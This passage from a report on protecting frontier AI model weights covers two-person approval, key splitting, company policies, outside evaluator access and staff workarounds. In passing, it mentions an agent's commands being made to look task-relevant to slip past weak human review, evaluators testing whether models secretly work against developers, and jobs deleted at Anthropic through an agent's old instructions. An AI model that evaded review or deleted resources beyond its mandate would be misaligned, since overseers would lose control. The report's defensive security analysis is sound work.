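6. **Log entry.** The service records the names, purpose, fingerprints, destination, times and number of bytes sent. Neither the researcher nor the approvers can edit the entry.
7. **Review.** Within a week, someone who took no part compares the entry with the request. If the team had approval for 1 TB and the machine sent 1.2 TB, somebody has to explain the difference.
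8. **Deletion.** On the agreed date, the enclave destroys the key to this copy, which makes the encrypted files unreadable, and then deletes them. Keeping them longer takes a new request.

Deletion is the hardest step to verify, because destroying a key does not erase any copy that someone made while the files were decrypted.

### Which actions need approval, and which can't have it

Approval works for actions that are rare and that someone can describe beforehand:

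- giving a person or an AI agent read access to weight files
- sending weights to a new site, cloud provider or partner
- releasing a decryption key to a program that has not held it before
- raising an outbound cap or adding an exception to it
- destroying the last copy of a checkpoint
- changing the list of approvers, the approval software or its logs

The last item is easy to forget, but the other rules offer little protection if one administrator can add a friend to the list of approvers.

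Most transfers of weights are between machines, and people can't approve them one at a time. Suppose the company runs 500 copies of the example model, each of which reloads its weights once a day, while a training run saves a checkpoint every hour. That makes 524 transfers a day, or 1,048 approvals if each transfer needs two, and replacing a server that fails at 3 a.m. can't wait for approval. During training, chips also exchange pieces of the model many times a second.

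For these transfers, two people can approve a rule instead. The rule might let one named program copy weights from one store to any machine that proves, through attestation, that it runs the expected software. Nobody can log in with the program's account, and any change to the program or the rule needs fresh approval. In October 2024, Anthropic planned a similar combination of multi-party authorization and mandatory code review for production software. The code review matters as much as the approvals, because one malicious line in an approved copying program could send weights to the wrong place every day with valid permission.

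### Policy, software and cryptography

A company can enforce approval by policy alone, with a written rule that two people must approve every export but no change to storage permissions. The rule stops honest staff from skipping approval when they are in a hurry, and it gives the company grounds to dismiss anyone who ignores it. It won't stop a thief, because a single unapproved export is enough to steal the weights.

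When software enforces the requirement, an access service withholds permission until it has recorded the second approval, as OpenAI's AccessManager did in 2024. A thief then has to get around the service. For example, an administrator might edit the service's database or find a backup in storage that the service doesn't control.

Cryptographic enforcement keeps the weights encrypted and divides control of the key, so no single administrator can decrypt them and a copy of the storage is useless without the key. But a chip needs decrypted weights to run the model, so splitting the key protects them only in storage and in transit. While the model is running, the company depends on the chip's own protections and on limiting what code may run.

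### Sharing a key among three people

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a number, such as an encryption key, into shares for several people, so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild the number and any smaller group learns nothing about it. When two out of three people must agree, each share is a point on a straight line, and it takes two points to determine the line.

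In a toy example the secret is 7. A computer picks a random slope, here 4, and does all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11:

f(x) = 7 + 4x (mod 11)
Share 1: f(1) = 11, which leaves 0
Share 2: f(2) = 15, which leaves 4
Share 3: f(3) = 19, which leaves 8

The secret is f(0), the point where the line starts, and nobody receives that point. Any two people can work back to it:

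Shares 1 and 2: slope = (4 − 0) ÷ (2 − 1) = 4, so f(0) = 0 − 4 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11
Shares 1 and 3: slope = (8 − 0) ÷ (3 − 1) = 4, so f(0) = 0 − 4 = −4, which is 7
Shares 2 and 3: slope = (8 − 4) ÷ (3 − 2) = 4, so f(0) = 4 − 8 = −4, which is 7

The holder of share 1 alone knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 11. The secret could be 7 with a slope of 4, 3 with a slope of 8, or 10 with a slope of 1. Every possible secret from 0 to 10 goes with exactly one slope. Since the computer chose the slope at random, all 11 secrets are still equally likely, and no amount of computing power would narrow them down.

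A real key might have 256 bits, and the computer would replace 11 with a prime number larger than any such key. Each share is then about 32 bytes long. The company splits the key rather than the weights because each share is as large as the secret, so splitting 1 TB of weights would produce three files of 1 TB each.

If someone who holds a share leaves the company, the computer can draw a new line through the same secret. With f(x) = 7 + 9x, the new shares are 5, 3 and 1. Combining the first old share with the second new share would give a slope of 3 and the wrong secret, 8. But two old shares would still give 7, so the people who stay have to destroy their old shares.

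Splitting a decryption key among several people is weakest when the holders combine their shares. If they do this on one person's laptop, that person could keep the whole key and later decrypt files without the others. Tamper-resistant hardware can instead combine the shares, decrypt one approved file and erase the key. Another option is threshold decryption, in which each holder's device does part of the calculation and the complete key never exists in one place.

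Losing shares is also a risk. If two of the three disappear, nobody can read the files again, so a company might prefer requiring three out of five shares for long-term archives. Secret sharing makes the most sense for a few master keys that people seldom use. Approval software is more convenient for daily requests, and it records why each person wanted access.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and the SL5 draft require

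Anthropic had automated its two-party control by May 2025. An employee who wants access to weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic said this adds peer review and makes it less likely that one compromised account exposes the weights. It also reduces the number of accounts with access that the security team has to watch.

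Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists this approval requirement among ten controls that protect weights and says it also covers other sensitive resources. Some of the other nine make approval harder to evade. For example, cloud storage rules block anyone from writing weights outside the security perimeter, and staff with privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour. The public description specifies "a second employee" but does not say that this person must come from another reporting line. Anthropic redacted part of the entry for public safety, so the actual rule may be stricter.

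OpenAI already required several people to approve access to unreleased weights when it found, in August 2026, that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It then strengthened the controls around Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption and "enhanced access controls" for Astra's checkpoints among the new controls. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that people hold whether or not they currently need them.

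The system card's section on internal deployment doesn't specify who can release the encryption keys, and the protection encryption adds depends heavily on this. If the storage system automatically decrypts a checkpoint for anyone with permission to open it, encryption stops someone who steals the disks but not an employee with access. Requiring two people to release the key would restrain that employee too.

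Thiergart's draft standard for SL5 asks for more than either company describes in public. It emphasises dual authorization for operations on protected models and on the keys that guard them. The company has to enforce this technically, by splitting keys or using approval software, and not just through a written policy. For any operation on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian, from the most heavily vetted of five staff levels. The draft has companies rescreen custodians every 13 months, but it treats dual authorization as particularly important because it considers private vetting limited against sophisticated adversaries.

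The draft also applies the two-person rule to rooms with equipment on the protected network. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and a custodian must escort visitors. This guards against thefts that approval software can't detect, such as by someone opening a server rack. It would also prevent anyone from staying late alone to finish an experiment.

### The dispute over insiders

Requiring a second person's approval mainly defends against insiders, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its protections stop the insiders best placed to steal weights. Until May 2025, its ASL-3 standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders.

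Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request time-limited access. Anyone who can request weights through the two-party system therefore counts as sophisticated. The standard still covered "basic" insiders, who have no such access and can't request it.

Later in 2025, a critic argued in an online discussion that Anthropic was probably failing to meet even this narrower standard. The argument had four steps:

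1. The standard promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Claude's weights were in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. With a senior executive's support, an espionage team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

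The critic did not expect this to happen, and put the chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. The critic did not consider Anthropic reckless, but objected that the policy promised more than the company could deliver.

An Anthropic security official replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every deployment environment, including the cloud, without exception. Another employee said the May change had put this threat out of scope. The critic objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and that the wider reading would exclude perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

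The employee then interpreted "sophisticated insiders" more narrowly, as only people authorized to access the weights, and did not know why the policy's wording was broader. On that reading, a data centre worker with physical access but no authorization is in scope. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such workers, but had not followed all the details of how it checked its partners' security.

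The remaining factual question was whether a host company could extract the weights. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff can reach customers' data, and to an outside review that found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access have long been able to break into hardware. Neither side had a test in which a well-funded team tried to get weights out of a machine it controlled. The critic showed that the policy was badly worded, but the claim that Anthropic was breaking it remains unproven.

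Anthropic's approval software does little to stop a team that reads a machine's memory, because the team never files a request. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent security controls, including their own approvals for access. Those controls would restrain a dishonest technician, but not necessarily a team acting on an executive's orders.

One participant warned that if the exclusion covers a large share of technical staff, it may also weaken protection against criminal gangs, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. Two-party approval helps because an intruder with one stolen account can't approve their own request. But an intruder on the employee's computer can wait until the employee gets legitimate access and then use it, which leaves egress caps to limit the theft.

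Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 as bringing insiders back into scope, but the Risk Report from the same month still leaves out sophisticated insiders. Anthropic says there that defending against them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The report also keeps the broad definition, which includes people who can merely request access, although the employee in the online discussion had promised to argue for clearer wording. Anthropic's summaries of the next three policy updates, up to version 3.3 on 26 May 2026, list no change concerning insiders.

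### How approval fails, and the signs

Approvers who never see a bad request stop looking for one. Anthropic observed this when employees reviewed commands proposed by its coding agent. The reviews appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because the overwhelming majority of commands were harmless. Exports of weights are rarer and more serious, so people will probably review them more carefully, but someone who has approved 200 honest requests will still expect the next one to be honest.

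The clearest sign that an approver isn't checking requests is how quickly they approve them. If a request lists 12 files and the approver confirms it four seconds after opening it, they can't have checked the list. A company can measure approval times for every approver, and can plant faulty requests as it would for code reviewers.

Two colleagues may also start routinely approving each other's requests, usually because the person at the next desk answers quickly. If the system picks one of ten eligible approvers at random for each request, the chance that a specific person, named in advance, gets five requests in a row from one colleague is 1 in 100,000. A run like that in the log means that someone is choosing the approver.

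Collusion is harder to see, since both people will make the request look normal. Requiring two people still helps a great deal if they are independent. Suppose 20 employees can request or approve exports, and each has a 1% chance of being dishonest or hacked:

At least one of the 20: 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%
At least two of the 20: 1.7%

The second figure is too optimistic if one cause can affect several people. The same malware might infect both laptops, or one manager might pressure two subordinates. Choosing approvers at random makes conspiracy harder, because a dishonest employee can't be sure that an accomplice will get the request. US government guidance, which Thiergart reproduces, recommends considering rotation for the same reason.

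AI agents can also make two approvals depend on one cause. If an employee's agent writes the request and the approver relies on an agent's summary of it, both agents may run on the same model and share its flaws. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude helped to review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, which is reasonable for minor edits. For requests to copy or export weights, an agent can help an approver by pointing out an unusual destination, but it should not count as one of the two people.

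Requiring several approvers also causes delays when some of them are absent. If an export needs two particular people and each is available 80% of the time, both are available only 64% of the time. If any two out of five can approve it, enough people are available 99% of the time. When there are too few approvers, requests wait overnight, and people start asking for a month's access to avoid asking again next week. Some approvers may leave a hardware key with a colleague before going on holiday, which lets one person give both approvals. The log can reveal this if it shows someone approving a request from the office while they are supposed to be away.

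Emergencies need separate rules. The same government guidance warns organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when safety demands an immediate response. Most urgent actions with weights involve stopping something, such as closing a link, cancelling a permission or halting a job, and one person should be able to do any of these alone. Very few emergencies require someone to send weights out. The most likely is the loss of a data centre, and the company can prepare for it by keeping an encrypted backup elsewhere under a rule that two people approved in advance. Emergency exports should therefore be close to zero. If there are several a month, staff are probably using the emergency route for ordinary work.

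## Admitting outside researchers and evaluators

Outside evaluators test a developer's models and check its safety claims. The developer has less power to vet or discipline them than it has with its own employees, and they may work on a competitor's model next. But if no outsider can examine the models closely, the public has to take the developer's word that they are safe.

### Why outsiders ask for more than text

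*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that a rigorous audit may need access to the model's internals, along with information about its training and safety filters. An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarises the shortcomings of this approach. Auditors can try only a limited number of prompts, which they choose based on their own guesses about what might go wrong. They may also misjudge what caused an answer because they don't know how the company designed the model.

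An auditor who can see only a model's text output can miss rare behaviour. Suppose the example model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who samples 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of never seeing it. With access to output probabilities, the auditor can write out the dangerous answer and calculate its probability in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only for wordings the auditor thinks of, so sampling is still necessary.

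Charnock and colleagues say evaluators also lack time. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With longer access, evaluators can fix faulty tests and rerun them, which makes overstating a danger less likely.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" but doesn't define "sufficient". Charnock and colleagues suggest interpreting the code's "best practice" as black-box access with minimal information, "the state of the art" as grey-box access, and "more innovative" processes as white-box access. Hurel and colleagues report that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, found no agreed minimum.

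The argument for deeper access is convincing, but it doesn't follow that auditors need the weight files. A server can give them probabilities and activations and let them fine-tune the model, as it can for the company's own staff. Information about training is harder to provide safely, because auditors will still know it after the audit ends.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Where the auditor works | What the auditor can learn | Main weakness |
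|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | At their own office, through a mediated API | Results of the operations on offer | Little context, and the developer can read the test questions |
| Visit to the developer | On company machines, for a fixed task | Selected models, documents and transcripts | Short visits and a narrow scope |
| Embedding with staff-like access | In the company's internal systems, for weeks or months | Much of what the company's own risk assessors know | Trade secrets can leave in people's heads |
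| Protected machine | Remotely, with their code running beside the weights | Only the agreed results | Hard to operate, and little context |

A research API is the easiest form of access to offer to many people at once. It suits evaluators who already know what to measure, but they can't learn through it that the company trained the model in an unusual way or ignored an earlier warning.

A visit can reveal such things if it lasts long enough. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first got two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. More permissions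 alone wouldn't have enabled them to analyse it all themselves.

Companies can borrow safeguards from other industries for visits by outsiders. Charnock and colleagues list temporary accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms, escorts and personnel screening. They also suggest appointing one employee to coordinate the evaluation, since outside reviews take up staff time.

Embedded evaluators can use the same secure research environment as employees, including its workstations, mediated API and logs, without getting raw access to the weights. Developers are more concerned about what evaluators learn, because someone who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two precautions under discussion in October 2026: having company staff observe embedded teams, and barring evaluators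 from working at two developers at once. If the observer also sits in on interviews, employees may be less frank in front of a colleague.

### Running an auditor's code on the developer's weights

A good test contains questions the developer hasn't seen. If the questions end up in the training data, a high score may show only that the model memorised the answers. An auditor who runs the test through an ordinary API exposes the questions to the developer, but sending the auditor a copy of the model exposes the weights. Confidential computing is meant to avoid both problems by using hardware to isolate a program from everyone, including the owner of the machine.

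Engineers call the isolated area a secure enclave. It is much smaller than a weight enclave, because it covers part of one machine or a few linked chips rather than a section of the network. Suppose an auditor has 2,000 secret questions about biological weapons and wants to know how many the example model answers correctly:

1. The two sides agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions, grades the answers and returns one score. Each side inspects the code and calculates the fingerprint of the finished program.
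2. The machine starts the program in memory that the processor encrypts. The operating system and its administrators can't read that memory. The example model needs at least six accelerator chips, so those chips and the connections between them need protection too.
3. The program creates a pair of keys inside the isolated memory. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt data, but only the program holds the private key that decrypts it.
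4. The processor produces an attestation, a signed statement that contains the program's fingerprint and its public key. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The statement also includes a fresh random number from each side, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new.
5. Both sides check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the weights with the public key, and the auditor does the same with the questions.
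6. The program decrypts both inputs and runs the test. Neither side can watch it.
7. The program releases the score, with a signature and the fingerprints of the weights and the question set. It then erases its keys and memory.

The result takes up a few bytes. Even if the program returned a right-or-wrong mark for each question, the output would be 250 bytes, and a thief would need 4 billion runs to extract 1 TB.

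The auditor might instead want to run code that the developer hasn't read, such as a new method for detecting lies from activations. The developer can then approve just a small outer program that blocks network access and limits the size of the output. As with reviewed jobs, this protects the weights much better than it protects a secret short enough to fit in the results.

Isolation doesn't protect against mistakes in the agreed program. If a bug copies part of a layer into the results, the hardware will still run the program and output those weights.

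An attacker may also learn something without breaking the encryption, by measuring how long calculations take, how much power they use or how much data moves between chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, the traffic to each expert depends on the text, so the pattern could reveal something about the auditor's questions. The developer or its cloud provider usually has the machine in its own building, so it may be able to attack it physically, by tampering with the memory or extracting the chip's signing secret. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the whole arrangement relies on a secret the manufacturer holds.

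The developer could also supply the wrong model. A fingerprint shows which weights the auditor tested, but not whether customers or staff use the same ones. Showing this would require the servers in daily use to attest to the same fingerprint. The auditor would still learn nothing about the model's training or about incidents inside the company.

Charnock and colleagues consider secure enclaves a promising way to give auditors deeper access, but caution that the tools probably need to handle large calculations more efficiently and become easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. All the parties also have to be online at the same time, which is inconvenient. For now, enclaves seem best suited to fixed tests with secret questions, while open-ended investigations need people inside the company.

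### RUSI's access and risk matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has developed a framework that tries to match each kind of outside access with its risks. Hurel and colleagues based it on three online workshops between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts. The 39 participants included evaluators, security specialists, policy experts and staff of frontier developers. Some of them, along with other specialists, reviewed drafts in early 2026. The framework covers closed models and independent evaluators but not government regulators. Google supported the project.

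The framework divides access into seven types, although its summary gives the number as six. It uses the three levels from Charnock and colleagues to show how deep each type of access can be.

| Type of access | At the grey-box level | At the white-box level |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Token scores and raw reasoning | Raw activations |
| Reading internals | Selected activations, some facts about the architecture | All weights and internal states |
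| Changing internals | Fine-tuning | Any change to the weights |
| Configuration | System prompts and settings | Full deployment settings |
| Training and evaluation data | Descriptions of the data, test results | The training data itself and threat models |
| Tools and surroundings | Code execution, wider API access | All infrastructure and network settings |
| Computing hardware | Server configuration | Hardware and network specifications |

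The matrix gives each combination of access and risk an indicative severity rating. Its seven risk categories are model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and persistent access. Weaponisation is a possible result of these rather than a separate category.

For each risk, the framework proposes technical, procedural or contractual measures and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both. The measures follow familiar security principles, such as granting the least access a task requires, setting time limits and assuming that an attacker will eventually get in.

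Suppose an outside team wants to train a lie-detection probe at layer 40 of the example model. The team needs access to the model's internals, which it could use to collect enough activations to imitate the layer. A hacker could also steal a team member's password. The developer can address these risks with technical, procedural and contractual measures that still let the team do its research. It can train the probe on its own server and return only the 33 KB result. It can close the team's accounts on the last day, and the contract can require the team to report a lost laptop within hours.

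The matrix is useful mainly because it separates requests that companies might otherwise refuse as a group. For example, reading activations and copying weights carry very different risks, even though both can count as white-box access. But the severity ratings come from expert discussion rather than incident counts, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are not exhaustive. They also leave open how much access is sufficient, which evaluators and developers argue about most.

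### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to embed independent evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Within a week, more than 100 researchers and others had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks for access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, private conversations with staff, and freedom to publish with only narrow, time-limited redactions. It also says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

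Anthropic's first choice, the consulting company Accenture, fitted that last condition badly. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic would also pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Publication rights were another obstacle. Unnamed sources told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both developers wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

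Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

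Press accounts differ on what METR can see. The longer Reuters story describes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. A shorter version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists them as grounds for redaction and mentions only "certain" architecture details. If METR can't see the architecture at all, it will struggle to check interpretability results that depend on it.

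A separate METR project at Anthropic shows how redaction can limit what the public gains from deep access. METR used internal data and interviews to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published its main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details could help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His concern is legitimate, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

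OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. Their terms differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it may examine | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Code, datasets and training results; queries to checkpoints | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved employees only |
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including samples from its checkpoints | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
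| Transluce | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected evaluations and transcripts | No published results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals, through its own interpretability platform | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has six researchers at OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not because the information is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

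These terms mostly restrict information and conversations, and protecting the weights only partly explains why. Apollo and METR can query checkpoints without receiving the weight files. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Slack may well contain training secrets, so OpenAI has some reason to restrict it. But a company that compartmentalizes its know-how could let assessors read a channel about safety incidents without giving them access to one about a new training recipe.

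OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, likewise writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests for further access OpenAI declined. Its six weeks on site begin in early December, and the two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

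## Why staff work around controls, and how to prevent it

Outside evaluators leave after a few weeks or months, but a company's own researchers work under its controls every day. Most don't want to steal anything, but a researcher whose experiment is waiting for a slow approval may copy a checkpoint to a more convenient server or borrow the login of a colleague who already has access. These workarounds serve legitimate research, but they also make theft easier. The law firm Hogan Lovells's summary of RAND's list of attacks includes additional copies of weights that lack monitoring and proper oversight.

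Researchers in usable security, the study of how people cope with security measures, have asked since the late 1990s why honest staff work around controls. Their best evidence comes from offices and hospitals.

### Passwords in the 1990s

Anne Adams and Angela Sasse's 1999 paper "Users Are Not the Enemy" came from a study of the rising cost of password resets at BT, the British telecoms company, as Sasse recalls in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*. Adams and Sasse collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down in some form. One employee said this was because they had to choose a new password every month. Others kept the same word and changed the number at the end.

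The technology company gave each person a password partly so that its logs would show who had done what. Individual passwords didn't suit people who worked in groups, and some shared theirs. One employee cheerfully admitted to using other people's passwords for certain transactions so that the password's owner would be blamed if anything went wrong. The logs then named the wrong person, which was worse than having no logs.

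Adams and Sasse did not attribute this to carelessness, because most users took security seriously when they could see a reason for it. At the construction company, where the threats were obvious, staff protected their own passwords very well. But security departments told users little about real threats, so users made up their own rules. One user, for example, thought a stranger was unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name. The study relied on self-reports, and it can't show how many break-ins these habits caused.

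### Shadow security in a multinational

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company in the United States and Britain. The employees worked in areas such as customer service, finance and network maintenance, and each interview took about 50 minutes. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many broke the rules anyway:

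| What employees described | Number who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Security measures blocked a task | 53 |
| Following the rules slowed their work | 47 |
| They found their own solutions because IT support was slow | 38 |
| They wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used | 37 |
| Staff used colleagues' accounts while waiting for access | 13 |
| They kept local copies of files because the remote connection was poor | 12 |

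One new team member got access to the systems about four months after joining, when he was about to leave. Until then he had used other people's logins. Another employee learned to ask outside contacts to change a file's extension so it would get past the company's filter.

Kirlappos and colleagues call these practices "shadow security" because employees often tried to replace the official protection with their own. For example, one person moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted them, apparently unaware that someone might recover them. Managers often tolerated such habits or spread them. Fifty-seven participants had learned about security from their manager or colleagues, but none of the three managers interviewed had received security training.

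The participants volunteered through a company newsletter, so they may have had more complaints than most employees. But the interviewers didn't press anyone to admit breaking rules, and some people probably kept quiet. The counts are good evidence that these workarounds existed, but not of how common they were. *How Users Bypass Access Control* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012) also covers 118 people in a multinational company, and *Comply or die is dead* draws on 126 interviews. The three papers share authors and probably many of the same interviews, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

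### Workarounds in hospitals

For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, along with 19 security experts, IT workers and technology managers. They found that workarounds were the norm and that staff often taught them to newcomers as correct practice. At one hospital, clinicians put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that logged them out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to prevent timeouts.

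Staff usually had obvious reasons for working around controls. One doctor's dictation system logged him out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he lost almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day this way. Permissions also failed to keep up with people's duties. Trainee doctors moved to a new service every 30 days and lost access to their former patients' records, but colleagues still consulted them about those patients.

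Koppel and colleagues also mention a hospital technician who used a doctor's PIN to create fake patient reports. Where sharing credentials is normal, this kind of misuse can go unnoticed. They don't report how often each workaround occurred. AI researchers may also be more willing to wait than hospital staff, since a delayed experiment is rarely as urgent as a sick patient. But in both workplaces, people change roles and permissions expire.

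### The compliance budget

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) argue that small annoyances add up because people have a limited "budget" of effort that they will put into security before looking for a way to avoid it. The researchers asked 17 employees of two large commercial organisations why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended on how they thought compliance would burden or benefit them, and what it would do for the organisation.

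Every control draws on the same budget, so a rule that protects little can weaken one that protects a lot. Suppose a researcher will put up with 30 minutes of security work a day:

Ten repeated sign-ins × 2 minutes = 20 minutes
One request to open a checkpoint = 15 minutes
Total = 35 minutes

The software enforces the sign-ins, but the researcher can avoid the request by keeping yesterday's copy of the checkpoint. People drop the rule that is easiest to evade, which may well be the most important. If the company cut the sign-ins to two a day, the total would fall to 19 minutes and the researcher would have less reason to keep the copy.

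The 30-minute figure is invented, and 17 interviews can't establish that anyone has a fixed limit. Sasse's account of the research suggests that minutes would be the wrong measure, because the burden a person perceives matters more than the burden someone else could measure. A two-minute sign-in that interrupts a difficult piece of debugging may annoy a researcher more than a 15-minute form at the end of the day. It is also hard to tell which rules add little protection. Anthropic's hourly sign-in for privileged cloud accounts is a nuisance, but it limits how long a thief can use a stolen session.

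A control that staff can't evade can still harm the organisation in other ways. Sasse lists employees who stopped answering email from home, refused a company laptop, avoided working with outside organisations or left their employer. At an AI company, a researcher might quietly give up on an experiment, and the security logs wouldn't show it.

### Signs of workarounds in model research

There appears to be no study of how staff at AI companies work around controls on weights. The closest recent research is on software developers. *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) studied tools at a company that warn developers when they are about to store a password or key in shared code. Developers can override the warnings because some are false alarms, but the study found that false alarms were only part of the problem. The approved alternative, a tool designed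 to store such secrets safely, can also be difficult to use. *It Should Be Easy but…* (Neil, Mungara and colleagues, 2025) examined the trouble new users have with these tools.

AI companies have the conditions for workarounds. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that training a large language model takes many teams, so many people have access to the weights. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, for only as long as they need it. The following signs that this policy is working badly seem plausible, but they are guesses based on other workplaces.

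| Sign | Task that may be blocked | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several copies of one checkpoint in different places | Loading it again without another request or a long wait | Backups, or files that someone forgot |
| One account active in two places at once | Starting work before a new team member's access arrives | A long-running job, or a stolen password |
| Requests for "all checkpoints" for a month | Comparing checkpoints without asking for each one | A project that really needs them all |
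| More experiments on older or open models after a new control | Quick trial and error on the strongest model | A sensible choice of a cheaper model |

The last sign is the easiest to miss because nobody has broken a rule. The company may count it as a success, since fewer people use the protected model. But the results may be less useful if the research question required the strongest model.

A researcher may also let an AI agent use their own account if a separate one takes a week to arrange. The old instructions that led to the deleted jobs at Anthropic may also have been first given to save time, but that is a guess.

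Convenience copies also make real thefts harder to find. Suppose a company discovers 40 unexplained copies of checkpoints in a month, one of which is a theft. If its investigators only have time to examine five, chosen at random, they have a one in eight chance of finding the theft. If researchers had made only four convenience copies, the investigators could examine all five unexplained copies.

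### A procedure for repairing a control

Punishing everyone who breaks a rule is impractical when most people break it, and more training won't help someone who already understands the rule but can't work under it. Bartsch and Sasse recommend monitoring workarounds such as password sharing for signs that permissions are at fault. Suppose a security team finds 14 copies of one run's checkpoints on a shared server. It could go about the repair like this:

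1. **Observe the work.** The team spends a day or two with several researchers. Koppel and colleagues found that rules and access logs weren't enough to explain workarounds, and that they had to watch people and talk to them. Researchers will be franker if the company promises not to punish them for convenience copies they disclose. The multinational's chief security officer gave a similar assurance before the 118 interviews.
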